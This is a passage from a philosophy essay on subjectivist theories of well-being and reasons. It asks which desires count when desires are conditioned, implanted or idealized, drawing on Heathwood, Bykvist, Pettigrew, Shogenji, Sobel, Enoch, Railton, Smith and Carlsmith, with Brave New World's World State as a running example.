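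A subjectivist has to explain why it matters how people's desires were formed. If some ways of forming desires are bad whatever anyone wants, then how good a situation is no longer depends only on desires. If they are bad because we want people not to form desires in those ways, then we are again judging the situation by our actual desires. That may be the best way to understand the theory. We want people's values to grow out of experience and argument, even in situations where they would not want this themselves.

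### Accepting that the citizens are well off

Heathwood disputes that a bad origin is enough to make a desire defective. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he defends a simple theory on which people benefit whenever they get something they want for its own sake, in proportion to how strongly they want it. One of his cases is a man who watches late-night advertisements until he wants a Flowbee, a vacuum-powered haircutting device, more than anything else.

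Heathwood's theory counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. Artificially aroused desires often fail this condition. For example, a man persuaded by marketing to order a Flowbee, a haircutting gadget, may no longer want it when it arrives. Buying it may also wreck his budget and frustrate his other desires, leaving him worse off. But if he is delighted with it and can afford it, Heathwood says he is better off, however crude the marketing was.

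Some people would object that the man doesn't *really* want it. Heathwood replies that he can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. The theory already accounts for such conflicts, because satisfying the desire would frustrate the others. If he is right, the citizens of the World State have some of the most authentic desires anyone could have, because their conditioners have left them with hardly any conflicting desires.

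Heathwood can say that each citizen is well off without calling the society excellent. Moore had described people whose strongest desires are satisfied by perpetual indulgence in bestiality, and thought it absurd to call this "heaven indeed". Heathwood points out that a theory of well-being covers only how well each person is doing, and that we need another principle to judge the whole situation. He sees no contradiction in saying that everyone in Moore's heaven is well off and that it is a very sad state of affairs. We also care about people's virtue, dignity and achievements, which is why we can think someone is well off and still not wish their life on anybody.

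This is a reasonable account of what many readers feel about *Brave New World*. They can admit that the lift attendant is enjoying himself and still be sorry that anyone made him. But a subjectivist about value in general has to explain why dignity and achievement matter. If they matter only as far as the people in the society care about them, they don't matter in the World State. If they matter because we care about them, then we are judging the society by our actual desires, and Heathwood's separation of well-being from the value of situations has not removed the need to do so.

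The theory is also harder to accept when the conditioning begins in adult life. The lift attendant never had any other ambitions for the State to thwart. Suppose instead that the State arrests a schoolteacher who loves her work and conditions her in a single afternoon to be a contented lift attendant, which she wants to avoid as strongly as she has ever wanted anything. Because Heathwood counts a frustrated desire only while the person still has it, her desire counts against the conditioning only for that afternoon, whereas the satisfactions of running the lift may count in its favour for forty years. If she would have had an ordinary mixture of success and disappointment as a teacher, the theory may imply that the State made her better off. The faster and more completely the conditioning erased her old desires, the less they would count against it.

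## Which desires decide how good a life would be for someone

The schoolteacher would hate to run a lift, but once she became a lift attendant, she would not want to go back to teaching. Desires can change like this even when no World State changes them. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. She will come to prefer academic life if she moves to Oxford, and fiddling if she moves to Sweden. Bykvist's other example is a bachelor. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will be less demanding and prefer to be married.

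Whatever they choose, the philosopher will be glad of her choice and the bachelor will wish he had chosen differently. Neither can find out which life would be better just by asking which one they will prefer, because that depends on which one they choose. Some philosophers who believe in objective goods have the same problem. If they hold that married and single life are equally worthwhile, and that which is better for a particular person depends on what that person prefers, they still have to say which of the bachelor's preferences they mean.

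### Two principles that clash

Bykvist considers two natural ways of connecting a person's attitudes with their well-being. According to *World-Bound Well-Being*, a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. According to *Dominance*, one life is better for someone than another if they would prefer the first whichever of the two they were leading.

To favour something, in Bykvist's sense, is to feel positively about it, not merely to prefer it to its absence. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but feel neutral about not having one. If the preference alone were enough, people could improve their lives by coming to want not to have headaches and then not getting any.

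Dominance applies when the preference stays the same, as in this grid of Bykvist's, so it does not apply to the philosopher or the bachelor, whose preferences reverse.

| | About life 1 | About life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Held in life 1** | 0 | −2 |
| **Held in life 2** | 8 | 6 |

Each number in the lower row is 8 higher than the one above it, so we can think of a person who has the same preference in both lives but is more enthusiastic about everything in life 2. Suppose Ingrid can stay in her rainy home town as a teacher or take a dull sales job on a sunny island. If she stayed, she would be indifferent to her life as a teacher and mildly averse to the island job. The island sun would cheer her up so much that she would like both lives, but she would still prefer the teaching one.

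The two principles then contradict each other:

1. At home, Ingrid would be indifferent to her life. By World-Bound Well-Being, that life is not good for her.
2. On the island, she would favour her life. By the same principle, that life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for someone cannot be better for them than a life that is. So the life at home is not better for her than the life on the island.
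4. She would prefer the life at home whichever life she was leading. By Dominance, the life at home is better for her.

The proof uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it doesn't depend on comparing the strength of attitudes across rows. Halving the lower row, which reversed the verdict on the drugged life, makes no difference here, because 4 and 3 lead to the same contradiction as 8 and 6. Unless the conflict would disappear among idealized desires, we have to give up one of the principles.

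### Why Bykvist gives up Dominance

Many economists would keep Dominance and say that only comparisons matter. Bykvist replies with the case of a person who would score two lives both at −20 while leading one of them, and both at 20 while leading the other. This person never prefers either life, so anyone who looks only at preferences must conclude that the lives are equally good, even though the person would detest leading one and love leading the other.

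Dominance can also produce a circular ranking of three lives, A, B and C. Suppose someone's rankings, from best to worst, would be as follows.

| Life the person is leading | Ranking |
|---|---|
| **A** | C, A, B |
| **B** | A, B, C |
| **C** | B, C, A |

The person prefers A to B in both A and B, so A is better than B. In the same way, B is better than C and C is better than A. The person's preferences within each life are consistent, but together these comparisons mean that none of the three lives is best.

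Relying on the person's actual desires does not work well either. If these are the desires the person has in whichever life they end up leading, the philosopher would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what was best, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. Whatever the bachelor chose would turn out to be the worse option.

We could instead judge every life the person might have led by the desires they actually have. Bykvist objects that this leaves out people who never exist. If a couple might have had a child, one possible life might have been better for that child than another, but the child has no actual desires by which to compare them. The couple may have desires about these lives, but Bykvist thinks that a person's well-being must depend on that person's own attitudes. He also objects that this standard ignores how different someone might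 have become. These are good objections to a theory of well-being, but they don't count against a reader who condemns the World State by her own desires, because she can do so without claiming that its citizens are badly off.

Bykvist argues that we should not deduct anything for the bachelor's regret, because each score is for a whole life, including any regrets in it, and a further deduction would count the regret twice. It would also produce strange results. Suppose a woman would be indifferent to her life as a clerk, scoring it at 0, and would love her life as a gardener, scoring it at 20. As a clerk, she would wish she were a gardener. As a gardener, she would dream of being an opera star, a life she would score at 100. If we subtract from each life's score the gap between it and the life she would like best while living it, the clerk's life comes to −20 and the gardener's to −60. The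 life she would love would then come out worse than the one she would be indifferent to, only because she would dream of a third life that may not even be open to her.

Bykvist concludes that we should count the desires of each of a person's possible selves, but only desires about the life that self leads. This is the diagonal comparison. For Ingrid, it means comparing 0 for home with 6 for the island, so the island is better for her, although she would prefer home even while living on the island.

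This is hard to accept, because a friend who tells Ingrid that the island would be better for her has to add that she will never agree. But her life at home scores 8 only while she is away from it, which makes this more reasonable. If she went back, she would lose the good spirits that made life there look attractive.

### A life with implanted desires

Now suppose that the island has ordinary weather and Ingrid's employer gives its sales staff a brain implant that raises their opinion of everything by the same 8 points. The numbers in the grid do not change, so the island still scores higher on the diagonal.

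The implant need not deceive her. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a man whose life is already happy and meaningful to him, but who would be even better off on every general measure of subjective well-being if he took a certain pill. Such measures depend on attitudes such as his desires, attachments, pleasures and moral intuitions. Anyone who thinks that only these attitudes matter to how well off he is has to say that the pill would be good for him.

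Bykvist can resist this conclusion about Ingrid by excluding her implanted attitudes as inauthentic. Her life on the island would then have no score. But she may live there for forty years, and surely some of those years could go better for her than others. To say how well she is doing, we must either count her implanted attitudes after all or use the attitudes she would have had without the implant.

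Bykvist's argument against using attitudes from another life is weaker in this case. He asks why the attitudes someone would have in one life should count against another life they would love, provided that both sets of attitudes are equally well informed, rational and autonomous. If implanted attitudes are less autonomous, that condition is not met, and his argument no longer gives us a reason to ignore the −2 Ingrid would give the island without the implant.

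We could instead disregard only the attitudes that the implant has distorted. Bykvist gives priority to attitudes to a life as a whole, because they take account of how its parts fit together. But Ingrid also has attitudes to particular things. She dislikes toothache and enjoys her sister's visits, as she always has. If the implant affected only her opinion of her life as a whole, we could still use these other attitudes to tell a good year from a bad one. We could also say that when her employer made her cheerful about her career, her toothache did not become any less bad for her. This approach does not help if the implant changes everything she cares about, including whether she enjoys her sister's visits.

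### Agony that nobody minds yet

In *On What Matters*, Parfit presented what he called the Agony Argument, which he considered decisive against subjective theories of reasons. As David Sobel (2011) sets it out in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the argument begins with the premise that we have reason now to avoid future agony. But subjective theories imply that a person who has no present desire to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation, has no such reason. Parfit concludes that these theories are false.

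Parfit uses "agony" to mean having sensations that one intensely dislikes. Someone in agony therefore minds it, but it does not follow that they minded it beforehand. Suppose a man knows that the mushrooms on his plate will give him a night of agony next week. He imagines that night as vividly as he can, but the prospect doesn't bother him, and he eats the mushrooms. Hare would have said that he does not fully know what the night will be like. But if we reject conditional reflection, we have to admit that such a man is possible.

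Sobel agrees that the man has reason to leave the mushrooms alone, but thinks subjectivists can explain why. They can adopt what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help their later self get it. During the night, the man will have a reason to be free of the agony, because he will hate it. So he already has a reason to prevent it, whether or not he cares about it now.

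Parfit would answer that subjectivists have no right to the Reasons Transfer Principle, since it requires people to care about something whatever they happen to want. Sobel points out that subjectivists already accept requirements of this kind. For example, they may require someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk to prefer tea to milk. This limits which combinations of preferences people may have without settling which drink they should prefer. Similarly, the Reasons Transfer Principle applies only if a person is going to care about something, and it then requires them to take that into account.

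Parfit defined subjective theories as those that appeal only to *present* desires and aims. Sobel suspects that he was thinking of Bernard Williams's view that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, at least after sound deliberation, and a desire that someone will have only next week cannot explain what they do today. Sobel replies that if sound deliberation includes taking account of one's later reasons, anyone who deliberates soundly will be moved by them. If Parfit still refuses to call a theory that counts future desires subjective, Sobel is happy to give up the label, since on that theory all our reasons would still come from what we happen to care about.

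Thomas Nagel suggested that if we must take account of what we will want later, we may have to take account of what other people want too. Sobel answers that a person exists over time. The man who will be in agony next week is the same man who is eating the mushrooms, whereas his neighbour is somebody else. The principle also does not require us to satisfy desires we have given up. A boy of five who wants to drive a fire engine when he is fifty may have no interest in it by then. If only desires about what happens at the time we have them give us reasons, he will then have no reason to drive one, so there is no later reason for the principle to transfer to the present.

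This is a convincing reply about agony, but Sobel mostly sets aside cases in which a person's present values oppose their later ones. Someone who knows they will become vicious may not care that they will strongly want to torture people. Sobel admits that such cases need more work. He adds that Parfit cannot use them to restrict the principle, because Parfit thought our own future agony gives us reasons whatever we now think of the person we will become. That is a fair reply to Parfit, but it gives the schoolteacher little guidance. If she cannot escape the conditioning, then under the principle she should help her later self get what she will have reason to want. This seems right if it means leaving money for a dentist, but much less so if it means arranging for further conditioning.

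The principle also concerns reasons that a person *will* have. Before the philosopher chooses, it isn't settled whether she will have a fiddler's reasons or an academic's. We could extend the principle to the reasons she *would* have in each life, and it would then imply that she should avoid agony in both, without determining which life she should choose.

Sobel also suggests why a dislike of present pain carries such authority. He thinks subjectivists should give weight to attitudes that are accurately informed about their objects, and people are unusually well informed about sensations they are having. This gives some support to the diagonal, since a fiddler probably knows more about a fiddler's life than an academic does. But Ingrid also knows what her sales job is like, so if her implanted enthusiasm for it lacks authority, ignorance is not the reason.

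### What is good for someone and what they should choose

The Agony Argument is about what people have reason to do, whereas Bykvist's diagonal measures how good a life is for the person living it. Someone who thinks that only present desires give reasons can admit that the night of agony will be very bad for the man with the mushrooms, and need only deny that he has a reason to avoid it. This denial is unattractive, but it is not a mistake about his well-being.

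People can also have good reason to choose something that is worse for them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can't opt out later. Fernando would like to opt in now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He can still think he should opt in because other people need the money more, even if he accepts that this would frustrate his later desire and perhaps make him worse off then.

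If Heathwood is right, the schoolteacher would be better off running the lift. She can likewise admit this and still fight the people who come to condition her, because she may care more about her pupils than about her own well-being, or want never to become someone who has forgotten them.

### Combining the values of different selves

Pettigrew is concerned with what people should choose. His main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so the conservation job would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

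One option is to deny that her values would change. Someone may enjoy lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, while valuing the pleasure of eating in the same way all week. Pettigrew once told his brother that he might learn to like broccoli. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because the brother cares about enjoying his food, and he would enjoy the broccoli if he learned to like it.

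To treat Aneri in the same way, we would have to say that she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time. Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to join the police for a very slight gain, however much the job changed her, and he wonders what it would mean to value something one would give up so readily. He also describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but expects to stop caring about it once she has finished. On this view she would gain nothing by writing it, because she would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it. Pettigrew thinks it would still be quite rational for her to start.

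Aneri could instead ask which values she would like to have. This works for Giang, who cares only for serious things but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would probably make him value it more, so he should see more of her. But Aneri's wishes about her own values may change along with the values, and then she has to decide which wishes to follow. Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order desires should always prevail. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could resolve the conflict just as rationally by dropping the wish as by changing his taste.

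A third option is to treat values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable, so that Aneri's change of values would be a change of opinion. She could then use her present opinion, adjusted for anything she can learn from knowing how it will change. Pettigrew accepts that there are some objective facts about value, but finds it implausible that there are enough to settle exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity, or studying physics than playing in a band.

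His own proposal treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as members of a group and takes a weighted average of how strongly each of them values an outcome. A later self's valuation counts only for the outcome in which that self exists, much as on Bykvist's diagonal, but the present self's valuation counts for every outcome.

Suppose Aneri now scores conservation work at 7 and police work at 3. If she became a conservation officer, her values would not change and she would still score her job at 7. If she joined the police, she would come to score that job at 8. We can leave out her past selves to keep the sum short.

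| | Conservation work | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| **Score from Aneri now** | 7 | 3 |
| **Score from Aneri once in the job** | 7 | 8 |
| **Average with half the weight on her present values** | 7 | 5.5 |
| **Average with a tenth of the weight on her present values** | 7 | 7.5 |

If her present values have weight *w*, police work scores 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 5*w*. This is more than 7 only if *w* is less than one fifth. She chooses conservation when *w* is 1, since she then judges by her present desires alone, and joins the police when *w* is 0, since she then follows the diagonal.

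Uncertainty also matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that police work will not change her and she will keep scoring it at 3. Her expected later score for police work falls from 8 to (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 3), which is 7. Police work then ties with conservation at best, and ranks below it if her present values have any weight.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one or are close to it in time, and he rejects letting any single self decide everything. If the present self always decided, Aneri could never break free from her current values unless doing so served them. But there may be no single correct weighting, and with these numbers one person could reasonably choose the police where another would not.

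The calculation, like the diagonal, needs a common scale. If we moved the scale for Aneri's values as a police officer down by one point, her 8 would become a 7 and police work would lose its advantage. Pettigrew argues that we can find a common scale for the selves of one person.

He does not average beliefs in this way. A person's selves all want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if Aneri uses her best present estimate of how likely the job is to change her. They share no such aim in what they value, so a later self who loved police work could complain if Aneri ignored that love entirely.

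### Changing one's values for one's own good

Aneri's choice of job partly determines her values, so she might also ask which values it would be good for her to acquire. Subjectivists seem unable to advise her, since they hold that what is good for her depends on what she values. Shogenji (2025) argues in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* that they can give such advice without assuming that anything is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

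On Shogenji's *concurrent dual subjectivism*, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions they are aware of at that time match the conditions they value at that time. This awareness can be memory or anticipation, so someone who works now for a comfortable old age can already benefit from expecting it, if they value it now.

Shogenji imagines a person who could become a modestly successful musician or live a life of idleness and indulgence, and who currently values the two lives equally. A musician surrounded by other musicians would probably come to value that life more, whereas the idler would run out of new indulgences and get bored. But an idler, judging by an idler's values, might find a musician's diligence and self-discipline even worse than boredom, and so still prefer idleness.

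Shogenji calls this a judgement of *observed* well-being and says that we should compare *simulated* well-being instead. The idler should imagine how the musician's life would seem to someone with a musician's values. If W(x | y) is how well off the person would be in life x, judged by the values they would have in life y, we should compare W(musician | musician) with W(idler | idler). Both numbers are on Bykvist's diagonal, and the comparison gives the same result whichever of the two lives the person is living when they make it.

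Shogenji then calls a person's values *defective* if getting what they value would leave them with less simulated well-being than some alternative would. Someone who wants only to be idle can therefore want the wrong things, even though idleness is not objectively bad. They should seek circumstances that will change their values, for example by spending time with musicians or trying an instrument in easy stages. Ideally, they will come to like practising as well as playing. Shogenji regards this advice as objective, but it applies only if they value their future well-being.

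According to Shogenji, people with defective values will "regret" getting what they want, but this is a technical use of the word. An idler who never got bored might score life on the sofa at 5 and never think about music. If the idler would have scored a musician's life at 7, he has a regret in Shogenji's sense without feeling any. Bykvist's married man might be in the opposite position. If he scores his marriage at 6 and would have scored single life at −2 while living it, he has no regret in Shogenji's sense, even if he spends his evenings wishing he were single.

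Shogenji disagrees with Bykvist and Pettigrew about how often such comparisons have an answer. Someone might be happy in a life as a musician and equally free of regret in a life as a philosopher, but for such different reasons that neither life is better. This does not make the two lives equally good. A person may be unable to choose between a day on the beach and earning $110, and also between the beach and $120. If the beach were exactly as good as each sum, the two sums would be equally good, but $120 is obviously better. If this is right, it may be that neither Oxford nor Sweden is the better option for Bykvist's philosopher, and that neither choice would be a mistake.

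This view creates a problem for Shogenji's own theory, because we can call someone's values defective only when we can compare the lives. The comparison is fairly easy when one life leads to satisfaction and the other to boredom, but much harder when both lead to satisfaction, as they might for Aneri.

The advice to learn to like every part of one's life also recalls the World State's Director of Hatcheries. Shogenji recommends gentler methods, but the theory does not rule out conditioning or implants if they produce a better match between people's lives and their values. Ingrid's preference for teaching does not change this, since she would be more satisfied on the island. Shogenji would not accept our dislike of the implant as evidence against the theory either, because on Shogenji's view intuitions about imagined cases have no role in assessing theories of well-being.

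Ingrid can still refuse the implant. Shogenji's advice assumes, for simplicity, that a person making such a choice cares only about their own future well-being. If Ingrid also cares about her pupils, or about not letting an employer decide what she will enjoy, she can stay at home while agreeing with Shogenji that she would be better off on the island.

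## Whether idealized desires settle which desires count

When Ingrid turns down the implant, she knows what teaching and sales work would be like. People often know much less about their options, and many subjectivists hold that the desires that count are the ones a person would have if they knew enough.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. Eating it could still be good for him. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. On a *full-information* account, what is good for these people depends on what they would want if they knew the facts and understood what each option would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for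 its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for their well-being.

Philosophers disagree about how to idealize desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists theories based on what people would want if they had no relevant false beliefs, had completed Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, or deliberated faultlessly from the motivations they already have. Another theory is based on what they would want if they were ideally virtuous, but a subjectivist can use it only by explaining virtue without appealing to independent values.

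Being fully informed is itself an imagined situation. The informed person might want different things for their own life than for the person who is still uninformed. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, reports Sobel's example that learning something can be good for us, even though a self who already knew everything would never want more information. Sobel also imagines a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. The informed self has already tasted it and doesn't want any, but would recommend it to somebody who hasn't.

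### The defeated squash player

The American philosopher Peter Railton allowed for this difference in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want or pursue if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and made no reasoning errors. One of his examples is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whether or not the informed Lonnie wanted any himself.

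Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) contrasts two ways of consulting an idealized self. On the *example model*, we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want to do in their own circumstances. On the *advice model*, we have reason to do what they would want us to do in ours. Smith defends the advice model with a case from Gary Watson. A man has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would want to go over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual man is likely to hit his opponent if he goes near him, so his fully rational self would want him to smile and leave as soon as he can.

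| Whose desire | For whose circumstances | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| **The angry man** | The angry man's | To hit his opponent |
| **The calm man** | The calm man's | To shake hands |
| **The calm man** | The angry man's | To smile and leave |

The example model uses the calm man's wish to shake hands, a desire he has in the calm situation about that same situation. In Bykvist's grid, this desire would be on the diagonal. The advice model uses the calm man's desire about the angry man's situation, which is off the diagonal, like the drugged person's lukewarm view of the ordinary life. On the advice model, we therefore judge the actual situation by a desire the man would have only in another one, not by his actual desires or by the desires held in the situation we are judging.

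The advice is good for the man only if his calm self cares what happens to him. A self who knew everything might pity or despise us and want something for us that we would hate. Railton guards against this by asking what the informed self would want for the case in which it was in the actual person's condition and circumstances. Its own future in that imagined case then depends on the advice, much as Hare's teacher has to consider being John.

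### The conditional fallacy

Robert Shope described the general form of the example model's mistake in 1978 and called it the *conditional fallacy*. Philosophers commit it when they analyse a claim in terms of what would happen if some condition held, and overlook how the condition would change the case. Suppose we say that something is green if and only if it would look green with the light on. Mark Johnston imagined a chameleon that is green in the dark but would turn bright red as soon as anyone could see it, so this analysis wrongly implies that the chameleon in the dark is not green.

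Robert Johnson discussed the fallacy in accounts of reasons in 1999. The squash player has a reason to leave because he is angry, and he would lose that reason if he were calm. So we cannot find out what he has reason to do by asking what he would do if he were calm.

The advice model avoids the mistake as long as the advisor only has to want something, but the problem can return if the actual person has to hear the advice. The philosopher Kate Manne proposed that people have a reason to do something only if they would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with them. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, replies with the case of Ms Introvert, who gets very lonely without company but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. When she is lonely, she has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. But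 after a conversation with the advisor, she would not want to call her friend at all.

Manne can sometimes avoid such cases by imagining a shorter conversation. A man holding a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin has a reason to find out what is in it, but once the advisor had told him, he would have nothing left to find out. If the advisor says only that it isn't gin, he will want to find out what it is. This does not work for Ms Introvert, since Hyun stipulates that even the briefest conversation exhausts her. On Smith's model nobody has to talk to her, because her informed self can want her to call her friend without telling her so.

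But an advisor whose advice never reaches the person may recommend something that no sound deliberation could move her to do, and Bernard Williams denied that people can have reasons to do such things. Robertson imagines Emma, whose brain condition makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can already deliberate soundly. Emma seems to have a reason to take it. If she could deliberate soundly, she would not want to take it herself, though she might want the actual Emma to. Robertson is not sure that this refutes Williams. If it does, the advice model is right about Emma only because it gives up the link between her reasons and what she could decide to do.

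### Whether information removes implanted desires

Full information would correct the false beliefs that the experience machine creates, but it would not restore the wish for real friends that the machine removes. It also might not undo the World State's conditioning. A lift attendant could learn everything about the hatcheries and other societies and still want only to run the lift.

Information would remove some desires that other people have caused. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy might remove others, but whether a conditioned desire would survive it depends partly on how thorough the conditioning was. If surviving it were enough to make a desire respectable, the State could make the desires it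 instills respectable by conditioning people more thoroughly.

We also have to decide whose desires to idealize. Given full information before the State arrests her, the schoolteacher may still want never to run a lift, while the lift attendant she becomes may, given the same information, want to carry on. So the desires in the two rows of the grid can conflict even after we idealize both. Idealization therefore does not answer the argument that a society is excellent if it has conditioned everyone to love it.

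Smith has argued that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, in which case it would not matter whose desires we started with. But being informed and consistent does not seem to guarantee convergence. And if everyone did converge regardless of what they first wanted, we might doubt that value depended on their contingent attitudes.

Informing people can change their values as well as their beliefs. Suppose that full information includes knowing exactly how it feels to love running a lift. If Hare is right about conditional reflection, the teacher cannot fully know this without wanting to run the lift in the case where she becomes an attendant. If he is wrong, she can know it without having that desire, but only if we can give her the knowledge without making her love the job.

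Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. Being fully informed might seem to require reading it. He now thinks the book would brainwash him, but after reading it he would say it had shown him a better way to live. He already knows what the book would do to him, so learning more about its effects will not settle whether he should count the egoist's desires as his own idealized desires.

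### Knowing what every life is like

In the 1990s several philosophers doubted that one person could have all the information that the theory requires. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. For example, a shy person and an outgoing one experience the same party differently, and nobody can be thoroughly shy and thoroughly outgoing at once. If appreciating some lives requires traits that stop a person from appreciating others, no single viewpoint is adequate for comparing all lives.

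Sobel shared these doubts and gave the example of first kisses. To compare every first kiss you might have had, you would need to know what each would be like. But after the first few, you could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. We might imagine erasing your memory after each kiss and restoring all the memories at the end. You would then have to compare the kisses as someone who remembered hundreds of first kisses, and that person might not care about a first kiss the way you do.

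This is less of a problem for small choices. Someone wondering about pineapple only needs to taste it. Sobel also notes that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Even these modest standards are harder to apply to Bykvist's philosopher, who would need to appreciate academic life as an academic does and fiddling as a fiddler does. If she consulted a well-informed version of herself from each life, each version might recommend its own life.

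### Why a subjectivist should idealize

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what entitles subjectivists to improve people's desires. He compares the theory to checking the time on a watch. We keep the battery charged because a charged watch is more likely to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, we would not have this reason to charge it. Similarly, if our desires make things valuable, Enoch thinks we have no obvious reason to replace them with better-informed ones.

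Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible results, but Enoch regards this as ad hoc unless they have a principled reason to appeal to informed desires. They could point out that we already try to imagine our options more fully when we are unsure what would be good for us. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that subjectivists who openly revise our ordinary understanding of value can reject this belief and keep the practice. Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists had presented their theories as revisions of this kind, so the concession weakens Enoch's conclusion.

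Sobel answers that, in one sense, people who misunderstand an option want what they falsely imagine it to be, not the option itself. If I want to marry someone because I wrongly think we are compatible, my desire is not a response to what the marriage would be like. Idealization corrects this by giving people an accurate forecast of the option, including how it would feel. The forecast contains ordinary facts about the option, not facts about what is good.

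To show that this need not involve a hidden standard, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps help the person choose between the actual flavours rather than flavours mixed with toothpaste. The testers can design the procedure without knowing which flavour will win, and no flavour has to be the best independently of the person's tastes. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce the right answers would be unlikely to choose full information, since we can know little about what a fully informed person would want.

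Enoch also thought that subjectivists should start with actual desires, because they want a person's good to engage the person as they are. Sobel replies that something good for us need not feel alien just because we haven't yet discovered that we like it. It would be strange, for example, for a visitor to avoid asking local people about restaurants because their answers might change what he wanted to eat.

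Enoch was not satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. A later defence of idealization, *Normative Reasons*, compares values with colours. Even if a thing's colour depends on how it looks to us, we can still specify the conditions in which its looks count. The defence argues that ordinary talk about reasons assumes only that we can be wrong about them, not that they exist independently of our responses. The comparison shows that a response-based theory can allow for mistakes. But people mostly agree that daylight is better than a red lamp for judging colours, whereas the altruist and the egoist he would become disagree about whether reading the novel improves one's judgement of values.

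Sobel's reply to Enoch is convincing about options that people misunderstand, such as pineapple and marriages. But it does not help the schoolteacher decide between her own values and the lift attendant's, because both may know exactly what running a lift is like.

### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith had been inclined to accept idealizing subjectivism, but he came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative standard for their values. He considers whether we could justify a way of idealizing people without relying on their attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing more to learn from the world. But such a person would be very unlike us. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This advisor says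 that the value of this is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies. The advisor calls this a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith cannot tell whether the advisor has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

Facts also do not determine how people should settle conflicts between things they want for their own sake. Two versions of the same person might read every book, but in different orders, and end up with different values.

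We could instead let people's actual attitudes determine how to idealize them. But people can be as uncertain about this as about anything else they value, and they can choose badly. The girl whose family taught her that doubt is a sin might approve only of a process that never allowed her to doubt. If her present choice is beyond criticism, she will never have grounds to revise it. But if we say that she would choose differently once idealized, we need to specify which idealization we mean. We can't justify a process merely by showing that it would produce someone who approved of it, since effective brainwashing does that too.

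Carlsmith still sees some use for idealization, because many different idealization processes might agree about some things. For example, hardly any informed version of a person would want to devote their life to eating bricks, so even advisors who disagreed about other things could warn us against that. But he thinks that it is up to us how far to trust such advisors, and that we partly create our values when we decide. If he learned that his idealized self would be a monster, he could refuse to follow it.

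This refusal is a present desire about an imagined situation. The woman starting a music course has a similar desire when she wants careful listening, but not a pill, to change her taste. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore lets people judge the idealizing process by their actual desires. It is more modest than many subjectivists hoped, because it does not guarantee that the girl would be wrong to refuse to read.

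### Counting only the desires people have

Some subjectivists would rather not idealize desires. They hold that nothing is good for people unless it matters to them as they are, and that whatever does matter to them is to some extent good for them. Suppose a young man is enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but has no idea what the career involves, and gets annoyed when anyone tries to tell him. If he understood it, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist, though politics doesn't interest him now.

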